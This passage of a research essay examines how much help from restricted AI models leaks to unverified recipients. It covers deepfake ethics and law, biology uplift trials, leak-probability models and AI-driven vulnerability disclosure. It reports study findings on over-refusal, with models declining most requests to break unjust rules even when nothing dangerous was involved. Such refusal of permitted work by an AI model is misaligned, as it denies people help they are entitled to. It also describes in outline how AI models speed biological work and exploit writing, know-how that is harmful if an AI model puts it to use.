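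This improves on a single check at the time of application, because the norms apply to everyone who passes the output on. But they guide only people who know about them, and someone who receives a forwarded file may not know what setting it came from. The forum user who revealed the PHP flaws hadn't heard of any restriction. The norms are also unclear for many AI outputs outside software security, such as a model's answer to a sensitive question in virology. Nissenbaum's theory is about privacy, so applying it to an exploit, which isn't information about a person, stretches it somewhat.

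Models have not judged context reliably either. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sun and colleagues used contextual integrity to test whether safety judgments of the same question changed with the setting. Commercial models of the time failed to follow changes of context that people recognised.

### Does a private deepfake wrong anyone?

A deepfake is a synthetic image or recording that shows a real person doing something they didn't do. To test whether a deepfake can be objectionable merely because it exists, we need a case in which only its maker will ever see it. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) examines such a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man uses ordinary pictures that a woman posted online to make a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that he can't show the video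 to anyone. Öhman thinks most people would still say that the man did something wrong. This is hard to explain, because most people don't object to private sexual fantasies.

Öhman answers that the video looks harmless only in isolation. Pornographic deepfakes are morally significant because they are part of a larger social system that degrades women as a group. If this is right, the video contributes to a harm that comes from the whole practice, and the existence of any single private video makes almost no difference.

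Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains a lot about real deepfakes, but objects that it explains why deepfakes are bad for women, not why a particular deepfake wrongs the woman in it. He suspects most people would still think the maker had wronged the victim if the victim were a rich, white, heterosexual man. His own explanation starts from trespass, where a stranger who walks through your house wrongs you even if he takes and breaks nothing. People similarly have an interest in deciding what others may do with their likeness, and someone who uses a woman's face as raw material for a video overrides her authority over it. Someone who merely fantasises about her doesn't, because he extracts nothing from her and makes nothing out of it.

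Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent from having sex with them, which is why secretly filming a couple in a holiday flat wrongs them even if they were happy to sleep together. Benn argues that this also applies to deepfakes, because they usually look like the person and because the maker derived them from photographs of that person. The connection can become too weak to matter, for example if the maker uses only one pixel of someone's photograph to set a skin colour.

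According to Benn, defamation and invasion of privacy don't fully capture the wrong. Defamation requires damage to a person's public reputation, and the maker hasn't intruded on anything private if the original photograph was public and showed nothing sexual. A defender of contextual integrity could reply that posting a holiday photograph for friends doesn't release it for every purpose, but this reply also seems to depend on what the person in the photograph agreed to.

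Not everyone will find these arguments convincing. Kirkpatrick admits an "intuition stalemate" with people who see a private deepfake as a technological extension of fantasy, and addresses the account mainly to those who already think such deepfakes are wrong. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes worse than other deepfakes. That would be a problem for Benn's argument, which relies on sexual images creating a special demand for consent. It is less of a problem for Kirkpatrick's, which relies on people's authority over their likeness, sexual or not. But Kirkpatrick then has to explain why it seems fine to put a colleague's face on a film hero as a joke.

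Benn and Kirkpatrick seem to have the stronger argument about this case, although they establish a wrong rather than a harm in the ordinary sense. If they are right, the user's identity, employer and purpose are irrelevant, because none of them can replace the consent of the woman in the picture. The developer would have to verify her consent instead. People who think Öhman's imaginary video wrongs nobody still have a good reason to oppose real ones, because no technology can guarantee that a video will stay private.

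### Making and sharing in law

Legislators in the United States and Britain have drawn the line between making and sharing in different places. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery, meaning a fake intimate image, of an identifiable person through an online service. If the person is an adult, prosecutors have to show that:

- the person didn't consent to publication;
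- the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts isn't a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

Someone who makes such an image of an adult and keeps it to himself commits no offence under this Act. Congress also required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, which makes sense if the harm grows with the audience. For children, the publication offence depends on the publisher's intent, such as an intent to humiliate or harass the child, but older law also covers images that are never published. Benn notes that US law already prohibited creating and possessing sexual images of actual children in 1996, and that lawmakers later extended it to doctored images of identifiable children.

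The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image has to look like a photograph or film, but nobody else has to see it and the prosecution doesn't have to prove any harm. The maximum prison sentence is currently six months. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, and the government must review within two years how that defence is working.

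Parliament also made it an offence to *request* such an image, whether or not anyone creates it and wherever in the world the person asked is. This covers a man who lacks suitable software and asks someone else to make the image. If a court convicts him, it can take away the image and anything that contains it, because the law treats them as used for the crime.

These provisions came into force on 6 February 2026. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by a British law firm, attributes the timing to the controversy over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people had used to make sexualised edits of pictures. Critics had accused the government of acting too slowly.

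The British offence fits Benn's and Kirkpatrick's view of the wrong, and the American one fits the view that harm needs an audience. But neither law is strong evidence that its legislators held that view. A legislator who thinks that a private image wrongs nobody could still want to ban its creation, because once the image exists, nobody can be sure of preventing its spread. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) summarises the British rule as "Harm starts at the request", but this describes when the crime begins, which may not be when the harm does.

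The same note calls enforcement in an anonymous digital world the real test. If only the maker has seen an image, there is usually no witness or complaint, and the likeliest evidence is a record kept by the service that generated it. So although the developer can see almost nothing of what happens to an output after delivery, it is unusually well placed here. By refusing the request, it can completely prevent any wrong that depends on the content existing, at least as far as its own model is concerned.

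### Content that is dangerous outside its context

Developers need a way to recognise any-misuser harm in advance. *Blind Refusal* contains one attempt, although Pattison and colleagues designed it for another purpose. They wanted to know whether language models refuse to help people break unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, such as a curfew imposed by a military junta. They generated 1,290 requests for help, including some about good rules for comparison, and sent them to 18 model configurations. The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules.

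Some of those refusals might have had nothing to do with the rule. A tenant may have a good reason to get past a landlord's unfair lock, but instructions for doing so would also help a burglar. Pattison and colleagues therefore had a language model flag every request that would require "independently dangerous" knowledge, meaning knowledge that someone could take from a helpful answer and use to cause serious harm in a completely different context.

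They list seven categories of harmful knowledge: weapons and explosives, drugs, cybersecurity, financial fraud, physical security, biological and chemical agents, and identity documents. They exclude lying, legal strategy, knowledge of how to get through a bureaucracy, and benign public technical knowledge, such as how to use a VPN. For example, faking a phone's GPS location to escape monitoring is flagged, but hiding a subtenant from a landlord isn't.

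This is close to a test for the middle class, because any misuser could apply knowledge that transfers to any context. It would catch the exploit but probably miss the other four cases. An address is useful against only one person, and knowing a dangerous dose isn't the same as knowing how to manufacture a controlled drug. A false accusation and a fake sexual image don't teach their holders to do anything. A developer who used this test alone would miss most recipient-dependent harm and all existence-dependent harm.

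The flag may also catch too much, as Pattison and colleagues acknowledge. The model flagged 57.4% of the requests about bad rules, mostly because of the cybersecurity and physical security categories. A separate flag, for refusals that cited a harm unrelated to the rule, had a similar problem. The language model that applied it found such harms more often than two human reviewers did, and agreed with them only moderately. Models still refused 59.6% of the requests that were not flagged as dangerous, so dangerous content can't explain most of the refusals.

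The test's main weakness as a guide to onward transfer is that it gives a yes or no answer about something that varies by degree. It would flag both a way past one brand of office lock and a way into half the world's web servers. These differ in how many people could use the knowledge, how many potential victims there are and how long the method would keep working, which determine how much it matters if the knowledge leaks from a verified user.

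## How much of the help survives when only the text is passed on?

An unverified recipient can't ask the model follow-up questions. A saved conversation alone may give him nearly all the help the verified user got, or almost none, depending on the kind of help.

### Content, selection and correction

A model supplies content, such as facts, instructions and code. It also selects what matters, which is often harder. A manual on growing cells contains thousands of facts, and a beginner doesn't know which few explain why their cells are dying. The model can also correct the user when something goes wrong, because the user can describe a cloudy flask or paste in an error message and ask what happened.

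A saved transcript contains the information and the model's choice of what to include, but both fit the original user's problem. It may skip a step that she knew how to do and the recipient doesn't, or explain a machine he doesn't own. It may also show how the model corrected her mistakes, which helps him only if he makes the same ones. If he can phone her, she can correct some of his mistakes.

Reading someone else's conversation is a bit like overhearing it. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, one person described a set of odd shapes to a partner, who arranged matching cards in order. A third person listened and tried to do the same. The listeners heard every word but couldn't ask questions, and they arranged the cards less accurately than the partners, who could.

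An expert's transcript could be more useful to a novice than access to the model. The expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and saves the version that worked. A novice using the model on his own might never get that answer.

The share of the help that survives is (*S* − *N*) / (*L* − *N*), where *N* is the recipient's chance of success with only the internet, *S* is his chance if he also has the saved text, and *L* is his chance with live help from the model. If *N* is 5%, *L* is 17% and *S* is 11%, half of the help survives. The share exceeds one when an expert's transcript helps the recipient more than using the model himself would.

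### What the trials measured

Three trials from 2025 and 2026 estimate *N* and *L* for novices in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer.

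| Trial | Novices | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 153 | Several models plus the internet, against the internet alone | 5.2% against 6.6% finished the core tasks; risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Los Alamos | 10 | ChatGPT o1 plus the internet, against the internet alone | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 finished within two attempts |
| Computer-based | 57 | Several models, against the internet alone | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

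The Cambridge participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

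That interval includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The Los Alamos result is even less informative about the size of the effect, since the groups differed by one person. Experts there also helped anyone who got stuck, which is the kind of correction the AI was supposed to provide.

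The effect in the computer-based study was much clearer. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with assistance, and the assisted novices beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Cambridge transcripts and notebooks and found a reason other than the novices' clumsiness for the gap between the computer and the bench. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Across the AI group, 27 people went on to use a wrong combination, and another four chose the wrong method.

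That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 did. So the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count, though some of the others might have failed anyway. Mid-2025 models often gave bad advice on this choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

These novices lacked a short, correct answer. For that one step, a brief note from someone who had already solved the problem would have helped them more than access to several of the best models of the time. The computer-based study supports this. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253, so the novices either didn't get the available help or didn't trust it. A recipient who gets a checked answer from a verified user avoids that problem.

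Other evidence in the same study suggests that some of the help depends on live access to the model. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model label the participants' answers, and those of the AI group were 37 percentage points more likely to contain a major correction of an error. How often participants explained or researched things independently did not change significantly. If correction is the main reason the novices improved, a transcript would lose much of the benefit. But the interval around the 37-point estimate runs from 6 to 67 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

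### Nobody has measured the saved text

No published trial of laboratory or biological tasks seems to compare live help with a saved conversation. We have rough estimates of *N* and *L*, but we therefore have none of *S*, the number that matters most for onward transfer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift by sample size, design and several other features, but not by whether the help was live or saved.

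The nearest thing to evidence is one long virology task in the computer-based study, in which both groups received the published paper describing the key method. The AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, a difference that chance could easily explain. Perhaps live help adds little once people have the right document. But Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

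Research on persuasion and values already includes the missing comparison between conversation and fixed text. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared people who discussed a dilemma with a chatbot with people who read a fixed AI-written passage about it in the same interface, with typing disabled. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared a bot that could argue back with a static version limited to one paragraph per question. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) used fixed text from governments, so the groups differed in content as well as format. All three measured what people think or intend, and conversation may affect that quite differently from how it affects what they can do.

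A trial of ability could use harmless laboratory tasks and randomly assign novices to five groups:

- the internet only;
- the internet and an expert's saved conversation about the same task;
- the internet and an expert's saved conversation about a similar task with different equipment;
- the internet and live use of the model that produced those conversations;
- the internet, the saved conversation about the same task, and a weaker model that anyone can use.

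Comparing the matched conversation with live help would show what share of the help survives. The mismatched conversation would show how much of the value depends on fit, and the weaker model would show how much correction the recipient can get elsewhere.

The trial would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between live help and the internet alone, based on the standard formula and the Cambridge results for growing cells. If saved text preserved half the benefit, distinguishing it from live help would take nearly 800 per group, about ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial would also need a task where live help works, because the surviving share is meaningless when *L* is no higher than *N*, as in the Cambridge core tasks.

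It would be cheaper to start with computer tasks, since each person can attempt dozens. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies skilled staff, rather than money, as the main constraint on laboratory trials, and recommends piloting trial designs for expert participants now. Omitting experts matters because a recipient who already works in a laboratory probably needs less correction than a novice.

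### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but find hard to put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The length of certain wires was important, for example. Builders who copied a working laser got it right without knowing that it mattered, but those who followed a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong. A verified user who doesn't realize she knows such a detail can't type it into a chat.

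Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made similar arguments about biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent, because living organisms behave unpredictably and the skill to handle them is hard to acquire. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies the point to AI and emphasises muscle memory and hands-on mentorship, neither of which a model can learn from text on the internet.

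How much of this a transcript loses depends on the kind of skill. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates three:

- *weak* tacit knowledge, such as an undocumented tweak to a procedure, which someone could write down but usually hasn't;
- *somatic* tacit knowledge, such as the feel of using a pipette;
- *communal* tacit knowledge, which is spread over people with different specialities.

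A transcript can carry weak tacit knowledge very well, since a tweak that appears in a model's output is already written down. It can carry some communal tacit knowledge if the user asked about the right specialities. Neither a transcript nor a live model can help much with somatic skill.

Critics reply that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it sounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people lump basic bench skills together with expert judgment. By their estimate, a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. More than half of the Cambridge internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to depend on tacit skill.

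Models also supply some knowledge that used to be tacit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of obscure practical knowledge, with questions meant to be answerable only by people who had tried a procedure or knew someone in the field. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models can now troubleshoot in real time over video and audio.

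The critics are probably right that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence against someone with live access to a model, but their case is less worrying when the recipient has only a transcript. Jia and colleagues' point about basic skills applies to any recipient with a few weeks to practise, but troubleshooting over video can correct a user's mistakes only while the conversation lasts. So the more a model's usefulness comes from looking at the user's own failed experiment, the more an unverified recipient loses by having only the text.

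Models are still uneven at this sort of help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The best agent met about 41% of the grading criteria, and agents were much better at identifying what a measurement was than at choosing what to do next. At Los Alamos, an early version of the setup with video and audio repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

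A fixed format isn't always a handicap. Both Cambridge groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. A verified user who films her own lab work may therefore pass on more than the model told her.

### Outputs that lose little

Finished code is the clearest example of an output that stays useful when passed on. The computer carries out the same instructions whoever runs it, and the verified user has already tested the code and had the model fix the mistakes, so the recipient gets the corrected version. Criminals used cracked copies of commercial attack tools for years without help from the vendors.

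Some of the help is still lost, because an exploit written for one version of a program may only crash another. But the recipient gets an error message within seconds and can paste it into whatever model he has. Adapting code that nearly works is usually easier than writing it from scratch. A file for a 3D printer is similar, as long as the recipient's printer can handle the material.

A written laboratory procedure loses more of its value, since the recipient has to carry it out with different equipment and less practice. A general explanation of how something works is often the least useful to steal, because the recipient could have found most of it in a textbook. Recipients can also use outputs to help train other models, and then it hardly matters that they can't ask questions.

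### When a hint is enough

A recipient with a capable model may not need the output at all. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in an evening after hearing only that something was coming. In a case like that, the verified user's result helps a little in choosing what to work on, and the recipient's own model produces the content and corrects it.

In a small test, Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a one-sentence hint to each task. The hints pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had without giving the answer, and it then got all five right. In one task, the hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the model's score rose from 4 out of 20 to 15. They ran each hinted task only once, and their company sells data of this kind. More importantly, they knew the right answers when they wrote the hints.

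Extra information often fails to help when its author doesn't know what the recipient finds difficult. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, gave AI agents increasing amounts of biological detail about tasks involving two specialised programs. The detail helped with some tasks but not reliably, and on one task many models did worse with more of it. The agents' mistakes there were mostly in handling data and working independently, which the added biology didn't address.

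A hint from a verified user is more likely to be the useful kind. She probably applied for a restricted model because the public ones kept failing at some step, so its output tends to contain what they couldn't produce. She can reveal this without noticing, for example by mentioning to a friend which part of a program she has been asked to repair.

A hint can greatly reduce the cost of finding a flaw. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and that having a model examine each function costs $2. Searching them all costs $20,000. A rumour that the flaw is in one of the 100 functions that handle images cuts the cost to $200. The rumour helps only if the recipient's model can recognise the flaw when it examines the right function, so the value of a hint depends heavily on how far publicly available models lag behind restricted ones.

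How much of the help survives also depends on how much time and material the recipient needs to check a guess. He can try an exploit against a test machine in seconds and discard a hundred bad ones in a morning. Reilly and colleagues point out that each laboratory experiment takes weeks and uses up materials. A hint about which of several procedures to try first can save a biologist months, but he still has to grow the cells.

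## How likely is a leak, and what does a delay buy?

An unverified recipient gets no help from a saved output until somebody passes it on. The chance that somebody will depends on how many people have the output and how long they have to keep it to themselves. Nobody can measure this chance well, but a simple model shows how the two factors interact.

### A model with three numbers

Let *N* be the number of people who hold the output, *r* the yearly rate at which each of them leaks it, and *T* the number of years it has to stay secret. A leak is any transfer to someone outside the group, deliberate or not. Suppose for now that everyone leaks independently at the same constant rate.

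The probability that one holder keeps the secret for *T* years is then exp(−*rT*). The probability that all *N* holders keep it is exp(−*rT*) raised to the power *N*, or exp(−*NrT*), so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−*NrT*).

At an illustrative rate of *r* = 0.001 per year, a typical holder would leak about once in a thousand years.

| Holders | 14 days | 90 days | 1 year | 5 years |
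|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 2% | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 17% | 71% | 99% | Almost certain |

For a given *r*, the risk of a leak depends only on the product of *N* and *T*, so we can measure it in person-years of secrecy. Having 5,000 people keep a secret for two weeks is as risky as having 50 people keep it for a little under four years.

For content that expires, such as an exploit for a flaw that will soon be fixed, *T* is the time until it expires. Fixing the flaw in 14 days instead of 90 cuts the chance of a leak among 5,000 holders from 71% to 17%. It also leaves attackers less time to use whatever leaks. Averaged over all outcomes, including no leak, outsiders would have the exploit for about 38 days of the 90-day wait but 1.3 days of the 14-day wait.

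This gives a rough rule for deciding whether to give more people access. When the risk is small, the expected time that outsiders have a working exploit is about *NrT*²/2. If doubling the number of holders halves the time to a fix, the chance of a leak stays the same and that expected time falls by half. If the extra people don't speed up the fix, they only add risk.

For content that doesn't expire, the chance of a leak keeps rising over time. With 50 holders, it passes 60% after 20 years and 90% after 50 years. Choosing fewer holders delays a leak proportionally but doesn't prevent one unless the holders destroy their copies.

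### What happens when the assumptions fail

Colleagues share mail servers, folders and habits, so their leaks are correlated. Suppose the 5,000 holders leak as often on average, but always in batches of ten, because an intruder who gets into one mailbox gets into the others. The chance of any leak within 90 days then falls from 71% to 12%. But the same intruder probably finds every other restricted output the company has, so each leak is bigger. Correlation also makes the number of organisations a better guide to risk than the number of people.

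Organisations aren't equally careful either. If people leak at different rates, *Nr* becomes the sum of everybody's rates, and a few high rates can make up most of it. A careless firm with 50 holders, each leaking at a rate of 0.02 a year, adds as much risk as 1,000 typical holders. Excluding that firm would reduce the risk more than removing hundreds of careful people from the list.

A buyer changes *r* itself. Suppose someone offers enough money for an exploit to tempt one holder in a thousand. A group of 50 has about a 5% chance of including such a person, while a group of 5,000 almost certainly includes one. The buyer still has to find a willing seller, but a larger group also gives him more people to ask.

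### When everyone judges for themselves

A holder can also publish on purpose because they sincerely believe it is for the best. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this happens too often when each member of a group can act alone.

In their model, publishing has a true value *V*\*, which is negative if the harm would outweigh the good. Nobody knows *V*\*, so each person estimates it with random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, each person wrongly publishes a harmful result with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, not the average.

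Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V*\* is −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging that publishing is worthwhile, and with four people the chance that somebody publishes is about 50%. If publishing would be much worse, with *V*\* at −3, that chance is 6.5% with 50 people and 99.9% with 5,000.

This formula doesn't include time. People tend to decide when they first receive a result and again when circumstances change, so shortening an embargo helps less here than reducing the size of the group. Their errors aren't fully independent, since one rumour can change everyone's estimate at once. Chainguard's early release of the PHP fix looks like a case of the curse, although the company also had a reason to please its customers.

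Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members first share their information and reasoning, but that may be impossible when the dispute is about whether to share the information. Each person can instead ask whether publishing would still be right if their own estimate were the highest in the group, which means requiring a margin of safety. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting is zero for a person alone, 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four.

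The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action, as happened when the PHP security team made decisions by consensus. An embargo that required every member to approve the release might guard well against leaks but leave users exposed for far too long.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support a general rule of conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. In security, a researcher who publishes over a software maker's objections may be the only reason a flaw gets fixed. That is a good argument against letting the software maker decide alone, but a much weaker one for publishing a day or two before a fix that everyone knows is coming, when waiting does little harm. The usual fixed deadline for disclosure is a sensible compromise, because the finder sets the date before anyone has a strong opinion about the particular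 flaw.

### How fast do secrets really come out?

The best-known attempt to estimate *r* is in Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that thousands of scientists couldn't have kept faked moon landings or a cure for cancer secret for long. He took three real secrets that had come out and noted how many people might have known each one and how long it lasted. He then assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives a lower bound on the yearly leak rate per person, which he calls *p*.

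- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme involved up to 30,000 people and lasted about six years, which gives 0.0000041.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, involved up to 6,700 people and lasted 25 years after a cure was available, which gives 0.0000042.
- The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests involved up to 500 people and lasted six years after the agency knew of the problem, which gives 0.000245.

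The illustrative rate of 0.001 is about four times the highest of these and over 200 times the lowest. But Grimes deliberately counted too many people. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 people knew, the estimate would be 100 times higher.

Studying only secrets that came out creates an error in the other direction. Grimes concedes that this may make his rates too high, but thinks his generous headcounts more than compensate. His claim is hard to check because nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

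His formula also has two faults. First, it uses 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ as the yearly rate for the whole group. That rate can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure within a year can't exceed 63%, however many people know. For 5,000 people with a rate of 0.001 each, his formula gives a 22% chance within 90 days, while the simple model gives 71%. Second, when he accounts for conspirators dying, the chance that the secret has already come out eventually falls, which is impossible. He fixed this in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* by adding up the risk over time, but still capped the group's rate at 1. Neither fault changes his estimates of *p* by much.

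A more serious problem is that people keep an embargo for different reasons than they keep a scandal secret. Whistleblowers act out of conscience, and an embargo on a software flaw gives them little to expose. But surveillance staff are vetted and risk prison if they leak, while security researchers talk to each other as part of their job.

The PHP embargo suggests a much higher rate, though this estimate rests on guesses. If 1,000 people at the hundred or so companies knew for five weeks on average, they kept the secret for about 96 person-years before one known leak, or roughly 0.01 leaks per person-year. That is surely too high for embargoes in general, since we know about this one mainly because it leaked.

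| Basis for the rate | Yearly rate per person | 5,000 people for 14 days | 5,000 people for 90 days | 50 people for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.000004 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| FBI forensics | 0.000245 | 5% | 26% | 6% |
| Illustration | 0.001 | 17% | 71% | 22% |
| PHP, using guessed numbers | 0.01 | 85% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The range is too wide to put much trust in any single percentage. Comparisons are more reliable because *r* affects both sides. Whatever the true rate, keeping a secret among 5,000 people for 90 days involves 100 times as many person-years of secrecy as keeping it among 50 people for the same period.

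### Outlasting the danger

Supporters of access programmes can reasonably reply that a software flaw needs to stay secret only until it stops being dangerous. Even a 71% chance of a leak within 90 days is not a strong objection if defenders need only two weeks.

Anthropic made this case for Project Glasswing in May 2026. It expected many companies to develop models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview soon, and wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Defenders should therefore get to use such a model first. The argument works if they can find a flaw, fix it and install the patch before a leak occurs, an attacker discovers the same flaw independently, or someone releases an unrestricted model that lets anyone find it.

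Anthropic estimated that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that finders conventionally allow before they publish. Maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of this severity.

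November figures from Anthropic's updated disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) help to test the first of these reasons. They cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the dashboard's total for May, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
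|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. The 90-day window had closed by then, so an early count no longer explains the low percentage.

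The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller than 4,458. Of the reports in the November total, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company had also just removed many duplicates, and the May total may well contain duplicates too. Some maintainers will have decided that a real flaw wasn't worth fixing. But these factors together are unlikely to account for most of the backlog.

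The backlog is a collection of secrets that can leak. Suppose that ten people know about each unfixed flaw and that each person leaks any given flaw at an illustrative rate of 0.001. We should then expect about 44 flaws to leak within a year. If the reports are stored together in a few databases, it is more likely that none will leak for a long time and then hundreds will leak at once. The programme also later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

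Attackers may also find a flaw themselves, without a leak. The security firm VulnCheck expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and worries that adversaries will too. To include this in the model, we replace *Nr* with *Nr* + *d*, where *d* is the yearly rate at which some attacker finds the flaw independently. If that takes six months on average, *d* is 2. The chance that attackers have the flaw within 90 days is then 82% with 5,000 holders and 40% with 50, compared with 71% and 1.2% from leaks alone. Once *Nr* is well below *d*, reducing the number of holders further barely lowers the risk, and only a faster fix helps.

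The head start has worked much better when the people who learned of a flaw could also fix it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Customers of Claude Security, which then used a public model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

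### After the fix comes out

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs before users have installed it. Turning a fix into an attack used to take a while. The WannaCry malware of 2017 spread 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Both examples come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how much AI models have sped up this work.

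Researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with the program as it was before and after each fix. The model produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had put these fixes in its public source code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. An attacker with such a model could therefore have had more than two weeks to attack people who had no fix to install.

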